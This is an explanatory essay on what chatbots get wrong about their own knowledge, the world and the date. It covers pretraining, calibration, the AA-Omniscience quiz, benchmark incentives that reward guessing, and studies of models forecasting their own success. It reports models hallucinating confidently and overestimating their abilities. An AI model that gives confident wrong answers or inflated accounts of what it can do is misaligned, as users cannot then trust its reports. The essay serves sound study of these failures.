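# What chatbots get wrong about themselves, the world and the date

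## How chatbots acquire facts, and what knowing oneself, the world and the date would require

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are huge mathematical functions that predict how a text is likely to continue, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots now answer questions about almost anything, and many of the answers are good. But a chatbot that solves hard problems in mathematics can still misjudge whether it knows a minor fact, give two answers that cannot both be true, or get the current year wrong. All three failures stem partly from how chatbots acquire facts, so this section follows one fact from the page where it was written to the reply on a user's screen.

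### From the page to the weights

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual process. The developer gathers text, often trillions of tokens from web pages, books, encyclopedias and computer code, and filters out duplicates and junk. The model starts with random values for its weights, the adjustable numbers (more than a trillion in the largest models) that determine what it computes. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have given that token a higher probability.

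Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the next word is "Canberra". A model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.1, the negative natural logarithm of 0.9, while one that gave it 0.01 receives a penalty of about 4.6. Over trillions of such steps, training favours weights that link Canberra to Australia's capital, because they lower the penalty. The result is stored knowledge, meaning whatever a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Each fact depends on many weights, which are also used for many other facts, so the model has no separate entry for each fact as a database might.

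The documents conflict with one another, and *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) sorts the ways in which they do. Some conflicts are only apparent, as when "George Washington" is a president on most pages and a jazz trombonist, born in 1907, on a few. Some pages contradict each other outright, and others report the same event from opposed political positions. Many were correct when written but no longer are. Pretraining applies the same rule to all of them, so a page from 2015 and a page from 2025 that name different prime ministers each shift the weights toward the name they give.

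That rule penalizes a model only for errors in predicting the next token, so it does not directly require the model to learn where a claim came from or when it was true. Documents often carry this information in a byline or dateline, and a model can learn it because a dateline helps to predict the words below it. But a model that can predict "Canberra" without recording where the word appeared is not penalized for lacking that record.

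OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text has no "true/false" labels, so a model sees only examples of fluent language. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pretrained model will produce falsehoods even if every document is accurate. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them. If the text gives it once or never, the model has no pattern to infer it from, but it has learnt what birthdays look like, so it supplies a plausible date. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capital cities cause few errors because they appear in the text constantly.

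The usual word for such an error is hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. The model words it as confidently as a true statement. Its probabilities give a hint of the error, because probability spread thinly over 365 dates looks different from probability concentrated on one. But the hint is ambiguous, because the probabilities also reflect doubt about phrasing, such as whether "Canberra" or "the city of Canberra" comes next.

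### The assistant character

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example dialogues, then reward the replies that human raters or another model score highly. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they reward correct answers directly.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of what this does. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate the many characters who appear in text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the theory is right, a chatbot's statements about itself are mainly things that such a character would plausibly say, and the characters in the training text were mostly human. Anthropic's shorter version, *The persona selection model*, gives the example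 of Claude once telling company staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. The theory's proponents are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains, and whether it will still fit as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

### The context and the cutoff

After training, ordinary conversation does not change a model's weights. The model generates a continuation of one long text, called the context, which contains hidden instructions from the developer or operator (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any pages fetched by a search tool. A chatbot can therefore draw facts from its weights or from the context, but only the context can include news from after training.

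The date usually comes from the context. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps supply it in the system prompt at the start of every conversation. Programs that use the same models through Anthropic's developer interface do not get this prompt, so it is up to the developer to supply the date. A system prompt can also include news. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5 describes some events that happened after the model's training and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". It also instructs the model to search for anything newer, since the notice may be out of date.

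Context and stored knowledge can conflict. Liu and Roth give the example of a model whose weights point to Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services while a document in the context names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. The document is right in this case, but a search result can also be a hoax or be about someone else with the same name, so always trusting the context would also lead to errors.

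Stored knowledge runs out at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. The line is blurrier than the term suggests:

- Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for each model. The training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, ran through July 2025, but its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January. A likely reason is that people go on writing about any given month for years, which leaves the last months before a cutoff thinly covered.
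- Later material can leak in. A stated cutoff may refer to pretraining alone, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns, while the developer collected some of the data for post-training afterwards.
- Outsiders can only estimate the real line. The method in *Dated Data* (2024) measures month by month how well a model predicts the text of newspaper articles, and looks for the point where its predictions get worse.

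The gap between a model's cutoff and the present has become short for some products. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a cutoff of June 2026 for all four Claude models it listed. Some gap always remains, and people keep using a model for months after its release.

### Three abilities and their parts

"Does it know itself?" is too broad a question to test. The narrowest version concerns what a model knows, and tests whether its confidence, or its choice to abstain (to decline to answer or admit that it does not know), tracks whether its answer is right. Knowing what it can do is a separate matter, because a model might judge accurately which trivia questions it can answer but fail to predict whether it can repair a given piece of software, or how long the repair will take.

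A chatbot's knowledge of how it works is harder to test, because the training text is full of descriptions of language models. A chatbot can recite a correct account of them without sensing anything in itself, just as a medical student can explain how the liver works without sensing their own. Researchers therefore distinguish introspection, a report on an internal state that is caused by that state, from an inference that anyone could draw from outward evidence. They look for privileged access, meaning information a system has about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues also borrow psychology's distinction between monitoring and control. A system may detect that an answer is unreliable and still do nothing about it.

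A chatbot has a coherent worldview if its answers can all be true together. Coherent answers can still be false, as in a well-plotted novel, and someone who is right about nearly everything may still hold two beliefs that clash. Testers can check coherence without knowing the right answers, which is useful for questions about the future. They can reword a question or ask for linked probabilities. For example, a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is inconsistent with a 50% chance of no rain. In a more demanding test, they piece together the picture that thousands of separate answers imply, such as a street map, and check whether any real place could look like that. If a model answers a historian one way and a conspiracy theorist another, it is hard to tell whether it has no settled view or has one and is adapting its answers to the audience.

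A model's sense of time also has several parts. The simplest is today's date, which a model without a system prompt can only estimate from its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this estimate, which may differ. The declarative current year is the one a model gives when someone asks. The associative current year shows in the model's grammar. After "In 1960 there", the most likely next word is "was", and the associative current year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together become more likely than "was" and "were".

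Having the right date is not enough for a model to identify which of its facts are out of date. Some facts, such as the boiling point of water, stay the same, but others, such as the name of a company's chief executive, can change. To avoid stale answers, which were once true but no longer are, a model would have to compare the date with its own cutoff and work out what could have changed in between. A model also has no built-in measure of elapsed time. Its context is a string of text, so a reply after ten seconds looks the same as one after ten days unless the software adds a timestamp.

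### Ten answers: overconfidence and ranking

Much of the evidence on self-knowledge rests on two measures that are easy to confuse. Take a chatbot that answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each:

| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

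The chatbot's average confidence is 92%, but only six of its ten answers are right, so it is overconfident by 32 points. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and success rate. Strictly, the two must match at every level of confidence, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into confidence bands and averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Here, the seven answers at 90% or above average 95% confidence, and 86% of them are right. The three below 90% average 85% confidence, and all are wrong. The weighted average gap is again 32 points.

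Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of them; in the other, it has 90% and the wrong answer has 92%. The fraction 23/24, or 0.96, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet if you drew one right and one wrong answer at random and backed the one with the higher confidence. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

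This chatbot is badly overconfident but ranks its answers very well. Subtracting 32 points from every figure would make the average confidence match the success rate, but it would not change the AUROC, which depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same observation about a model that inflates all its confidences equally. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine the opposite failure, in which a system attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. On these ten questions, that system would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the four errors.

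Which measure matters depends on the use. A company that has graded a batch of answers can work around overconfidence by accepting only answers with confidence above, say, 93%, which in the example keeps five right answers and no wrong ones. A user who takes a figure of "85%" at face value has no such remedy. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a chatbot's choice of words, the number it types and its token probabilities measure different things, so a finding about one may not apply to the others.

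### Looking inside with a probe

Researchers with access to a model's internals can examine more than its answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. To build one, a researcher might run a thousand statements through the model, half true and half false, record the activations, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it sorts the remaining statements well, the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

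A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A mechanic can tell from the wear on a car's tyres how its owner brakes, but nothing in the car uses that wear to steer. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that a powerful enough probe may learn to do the task itself instead of reading an answer already in the activations. Better evidence comes from intervention, in which researchers alter the activations in the direction the probe has found and check whether the output changes to match. Without that step, a probe that picks out a chatbot's wrong answers doesn't show whether the chatbot could use the same signal to express doubt.

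### The eight cases

The evidence on these abilities comes from eight cases, six of them experiments and two incidents with public products. Each was chosen because it has a public record detailed enough to examine and bears on at least one of the parts above. The cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often chatbots fail. Each tests only one or two of the parts, so passing in one row of the table doesn't mean a model would pass in another.

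| Case | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| A quiz that penalises wrong answers | Knowing what one knows |
| Models that predict their own success and speed | Knowing what one can do, and how long it takes |
| Models that describe their own inner workings | Knowing how one works |
| Models trained on contradictory texts | Coherence when the sources clash |
| Forecasts from a single model | Coherence of probabilities |
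| Taxi routes through a city | Coherence of an implied map |
| Gemini 3 and the year 2025 | Today's date |
| Denials of Nicolás Maduro's capture | Which facts are current |

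## A quiz that penalises wrong answers: do models know what they do not know?

Most tests of factual knowledge count only right answers, so a model that admits ignorance scores no better than one that makes something up. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched a quiz called AA-Omniscience. It takes away a point for every wrong answer but none for "I don't know". Its first year of results shows fairly directly whether models abstain when they are about to be wrong, which is the narrowest kind of self-knowledge.

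### The questions and the two scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) described the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, reworded or dropped ambiguous ones, and filtered for those that current models found hard. Each question has one short answer, such as the type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop, or the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

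The model has to answer from stored knowledge, with no search tool and no documents in its context. The system prompt tells it to be clear when it does not know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model grades the reply. On the coal coke question, 24.8 is graded as correct, 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted.

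Besides accuracy (the percentage of all questions that a model gets right), Artificial Analysis reports two numbers:

- The **net score** is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Abstentions and partially correct answers count as zero, so the scale runs from −100 to 100.
- The **hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that are not correct, which includes the partial answers and the abstentions.

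Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the current leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, which is about 57% (12 out of 21). Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

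The quiz records whether the model answers or abstains on each question. That decision depends on how well the model distinguishes its good guesses from its bad ones, and on how high its confidence must be before it answers. The quiz doesn't measure calibration or AUROC, because it doesn't collect confidence ratings.

### Why hallucination rates are hard to compare

Of Fable 5.2's answers that were plainly right or wrong, about 13% were wrong (12 out of 91), on questions chosen for their difficulty. Its 57% rate is higher because it covers only the questions the model failed to get right, and every model has a different set of those.

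On the original question set, two Claude models gave almost the same number of wrong answers, though their hallucination rates differed nearly threefold. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Claude Fable 5.1, a very large one, had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. Out of every hundred questions, that was 84 for Haiku and 33 for Fable, so Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and Fable about 24. Fable also gave about four times as many correct answers.

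The hallucination rate can rise even when the model gets better. Suppose Fable 5.2 learnt one more fact and correctly answered a question it had previously left unanswered, so that out of 100 questions it now got 80 right and 12 wrong and left 8 unanswered. Its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index of model ability, and gives one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. On those weights, the extra fact would slightly lower the model's overall rating.

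Selection may also distort the comparison, because the questions a strong model misses are mostly ones that nearly every model misses. It may be harder for a model to recognize its ignorance on those than on the easier questions a weak model gets wrong. For all these reasons, the hallucination rate is most informative when two models have about the same accuracy.

### A year of results

At the launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 because it guessed less than GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both got more answers right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that on their scale, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

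The table shows some of the more informative models since then. All figures are percentages of the questions except the net score and the hallucination rate. For each model, Artificial Analysis published the accuracy and at least one of the other two measures, and the remaining figures are calculated from these.

| Date of figures | Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
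| Nov 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | −10 | 81% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 5 | 48% |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 16 | 90% |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 33 | 50% |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 20 | 86% |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 43 | 73% |
| Dec 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 57% |

Google's two Gemini models are the most useful pair to compare because their accuracy is nearly equal. Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly every question, and its hallucination rate at release was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost exactly as many questions right but only a little over half as many wrong. To cut its wrong answers that much by declining questions at random, it would have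 had to skip about 44% of the questions, and its accuracy would have dropped to around 31%. So it was probably declining questions it would have got wrong, unless it had also learnt so many new facts that they made up the loss.

In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard but finished 13 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on net score, because it usually guessed when it didn't have the answer. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models with public weights got more answers right but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates. Storing facts and recognizing which ones are missing seem to be partly separate abilities.

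Most of the gains in the summer of 2026 came from models knowing more. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this mainly to its higher accuracy. Fable 5.1 then attempted even more questions. The September figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) work out to 1.8 percentage points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so its net score did not change. By then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a point ahead, with a score of 44.

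Small differences between scores measured on different dates deserve some suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 at launch, and three months later Artificial Analysis reported 63.6% for nominally the same model. Some Fable 5 answers came from another model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system reroutes certain questions to it.

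In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the two sets of scores are not comparable, and easier questions probably do not explain the jump from 44 to 67 at the top of the table. There is also little sign that developers have trained on the public questions. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

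As at the launch, the most accurate models do not have the lowest hallucination rates. Two of Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have a rate of about 4%. A model can easily get a low rate by declining to answer, and one that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Models of its size usually get fewer than one question in ten right. The Gemini 4 models are much more capable than that, but they must know less than Fable 5.2, or at least answer fewer questions. Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate and a net score of 64 or less can't have an accuracy above about 66%, but it gives at most four or five wrong answers per hundred questions, against Fable's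 twelve.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, whose birthday argument explained why pretraining produces falsehoods, also tried to explain why post-training fails to remove them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) argues that the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. A model with confidence p in its best guess can expect p points for answering and none for abstaining, so it should answer however small p is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

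OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, an older quiz of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model what it is, and deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects

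p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns this into p − t, which is positive only when p is greater than t. So answering pays when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold and costs points when it falls short. For t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so a wrong answer cancels a right one and a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. For t = 0.75 the penalty is three points, and for t = 0.9 it is nine.

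AA-Omniscience uses the penalty for t = 0.5, which makes some hallucination rational. Consider a hypothetical model that judges perfectly what it knows. Out of 100 questions, it is certain of 70, is 60% confident on another 20, and has no idea about the last 10. It should attempt the 20 to maximize its net score. It would get 12 of them right and 8 wrong, for a net score of 74 and a hallucination rate of 8/18, or 44%. If it declined the 20, its hallucination rate would be zero but its net score would fall to 70. A high hallucination rate therefore doesn't prove that a model misjudges what it knows, because the model may be answering at a lower threshold.

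The penalty also determines which model wins. With three points off per error, Fable 5.2's current answers would earn 79 − 36 = 43, and a Gemini 4 model would beat that if it got at least half the questions right. With nine points off, Fable would score −29, less than the zero it would get by answering nothing. This is a little unfair to Fable, which might well abstain more if the instructions mentioned such a penalty. Jackson and colleagues have considered lowering the penalty to half a point, which would make it worthwhile to answer at any confidence above one third. There is no single correct penalty, because errors that are tolerable when brainstorming possible sources for an essay would be intolerable in a table of drug doses.

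### Objections to the incentive account

The algebra is hard to dispute, but it only shows what would maximize a benchmark score. Post-training adjusts a model's weights using rewards, not benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues suppose that benchmarks influence which training methods developers adopt, which seems likely but is hard to observe from outside.

Better evidence comes from studies of how training affects abstention. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models with rewards for correct answers and found that the rate at which they refused unanswerable questions fell by more than 80%. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), compared models across 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention and found that training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Both results fit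 the theory that models abstain less when training rewards correct answers but not abstention.

Another worry is that models keep guessing after the incentive has changed. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, yet GPT-5.5 still answered wrongly on 86% of the questions it didn't get right. One would expect the instruction to have more effect if guessing were a calculated response to the scoring rule, but the theory doesn't require models to calculate anything. Training can instil a habit of answering that one line in a prompt is too weak to undo. The line is also too vague to settle what a model should do at 60% confidence, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in numbers.

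Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that developers would have little reason to adopt the remedy even if it worked. If ChatGPT began to answer a large share of questions with "I don't know", users might leave for a chatbot that sounded more confident. The success of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the leaderboard suggests that at least one large developer thought it worthwhile to reduce wrong answers. It is weaker evidence of how ordinary users would react, because they mostly ask easier questions and often have a search tool switched on, so they would rarely see the extra abstentions.

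The objection that seems to me most serious for the remedy concerns p itself.

Penalising wrong answers can discourage a model from guessing when its confidence is low, but it does not prevent errors made with high confidence, such as stating a fact that has changed since the training data ended. A confidence threshold is useful only if something inside the model tracks whether its answer is likely to be right.

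### An early sign that models track their own knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a signal in models with up to 52 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions when the format was suitable.

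They then tried two kinds of self-assessment on open questions. In the first, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, and better still when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question. In the second, the researchers trained the model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it would get the question right. They made the training data by sampling many answers to each question and counting the correct ones.

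The second method worked well on trivia, the kind of question the model had trained on. It carried over only partly to arithmetic and programming, where the estimates still helped rank the questions but were poorly calibrated. The estimates also rose, as they should, when the researchers put a document containing the answer into the context.

The "mostly" in the title was fair, and models' confidence already tracked their accuracy to some extent years before AA-Omniscience. Post-training can weaken that link. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's expected calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

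### When a name seems familiar

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues described part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns of activity that each correspond roughly to a recognizable concept, and traced which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced a reply.

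Researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whatever the user asks. If the question contains a name that the model recognizes, another group of features, for known entities and known answers, suppresses the first group and the model goes on to answer. The model names basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, it replies that it can't find such a person, because the "can't answer" features have not been suppressed.

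The researchers tested this account by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model stopped declining and said that he played chess. This showed that the features affect whether the model answers, which a probe alone could not establish.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Its features for a known entity had apparently responded to his name and suppressed the default, so the model produced a plausible title. Recognizing a name doesn't guarantee recalling facts about the person, but the two go together often enough in the training text that a model could come to rely on the first as a sign of the second.

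It is unclear how far this generalizes, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a handful of prompts in one fairly small model and said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) offers some support, reporting features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 models. By adjusting these features, the researchers could make the chat version refuse questions about famous people or invent facts about unknown ones. The features came from the pretrained version, which suggests that post-training reused an existing signal.

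If large current models work in the same way, AA-Omniscience is close to a worst case for them, because many of its questions ask for an obscure detail about something familiar, like JavaScript or the Privy Council. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have traced the mechanism on these questions, but it would explain how a model can sensibly decline to answer a question about a person who doesn't exist and still invent the details of a real court case.

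### Training models to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added the penalty to training, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination, the same scoring rule as AA-Omniscience. Across four benchmarks, it reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, and a 21.1% improvement in a truthfulness score that also subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

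In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence with each answer, then subtracted from its score the square of the gap between that confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the model stated 90% confidence, but only 0.01 if it stated 10%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness, and accuracy was almost the same. Calibration was noticeably worse on datasets outside the training, much as Kadavath and colleagues had found three years earlier.

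A simpler fix is to change the training examples instead of the reward. Song, Shi and Zhao restored much of the lost tendency to refuse by making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data, with little loss of accuracy on the solvable ones. Their problems were mathematical, and a model can find a missing premise in a word problem by reading carefully. It can't find a fact missing from its own weights that way, so success on these problems doesn't guarantee success on factual questions.

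The models released in 2026 show that large reductions in hallucination rates are possible at full scale, though a leaderboard can't show how developers achieved them. Google's rates fell from around 90% to 4% in about a year. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than the model before it, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Its net score still improved by 7 points. Answering more often can be reasonable for a model that knows more if the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, but a user who can't check the answers might prefer the older, more cautious model.

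## Models asked to predict their own success and speed

Many chatbots now work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps by running commands and reading the results. An agent that takes on a job it can't do may waste hours of computing and damage the software it was supposed to repair, so its user would like to know beforehand whether it will succeed and how long it will take. A model that is good at abstaining on factual questions may still be bad at these forecasts, as Kadavath and colleagues' results on programming suggested.

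### Predicting success on a single task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on such forecasts. The first tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model read a task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in a single attempt. It then attempted the task in a separate conversation. The prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a serious mistake, but did not mention overconfidence.

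Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most models' predictions still separated the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC tended to rise. However, AUROC started low in the Claude family, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

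The models made these predictions without reasoning first. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise use it to solve a short problem and then report how it went.

Barkan and colleagues tested no people in the experiment, but for comparison they cite Cash and colleagues (2025), who asked people and models to predict how well they would do on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as the people's. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't set models apart from people, at least on short questions.

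A model's view of its own limits can also change between conversations. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write tasks they considered feasible or infeasible for themselves. Each model was then given 800 of its own tasks to attempt. At best, a model agreed with its earlier verdict 80% of the time. On tasks that tested the limits of their skill, models mostly erred towards overconfidence, calling a task feasible when they wrote it and infeasible when they had to do it.

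### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether models act on their forecasts and learn from failure. The model played a software contractor and received nine contract offers, one after another. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and found out whether the program was correct. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context.

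The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model then in the study had solved and 193 that they had all failed. They ran all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, each either solvable or unsolvable, so half the contracts overall were solvable. Leaving out borderline tasks should, if anything, have made the choice easier.

The payoffs match the scoring in AA-Omniscience, so a contract is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above one half. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success on every contract, its predicted profit is $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60 on each, or $5.40 on all nine, so it accepts them all. If its real chance is 50%, its average profit is $0.50 − $0.50 = $0. If the same model could predict exactly which tasks it would complete, it would accept only those, on average half of the nine, and make an average of $4.50 in total.

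Becoming more cautious helps only if the model can already rank the tasks to some extent. A model that turns down half the contracts at random still averages zero. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on half the contracts and 70% on the other half, but actually succeeds on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. If it accepts every contract it rates above 65%, it takes them all and breaks even. Now suppose a few failures lower all its estimates by ten points, to 80% and 60%. It then accepts only the first group and makes an average of $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 per contract. It now makes money, even though its ranking is no better and its estimates are still 20 points too high on average.

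Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from failure. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half the offers and its profits had risen, although its stated confidence had fallen only a little and its AUROC had not improved. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved in roughly the same way and also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, even though Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line.

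No model brought its average forecast down to the true 50%, even though the prompt included the statement that failing an accepted contract "indicates that you were overconfident".

### Were the decisions rational?

A model can lose money on contracts by misjudging its odds of success or by ignoring them. To find out which had happened, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far and looked for the confidence cutoff that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also indicated risk aversion; a model with a cutoff of 65%, for example, weighs a lost dollar about 1.9 times as heavily as a gained one (0.65/0.35). The researchers concluded that the models chose approximately rationally given their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were inaccurate.

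The evidence that the models decided rationally is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The models gave the forecast and the decision in the same reply, so a model may have made its decision match the number it had just written. If a model accepts almost everything, its decisions will also fit a low cutoff whatever its forecasts are.

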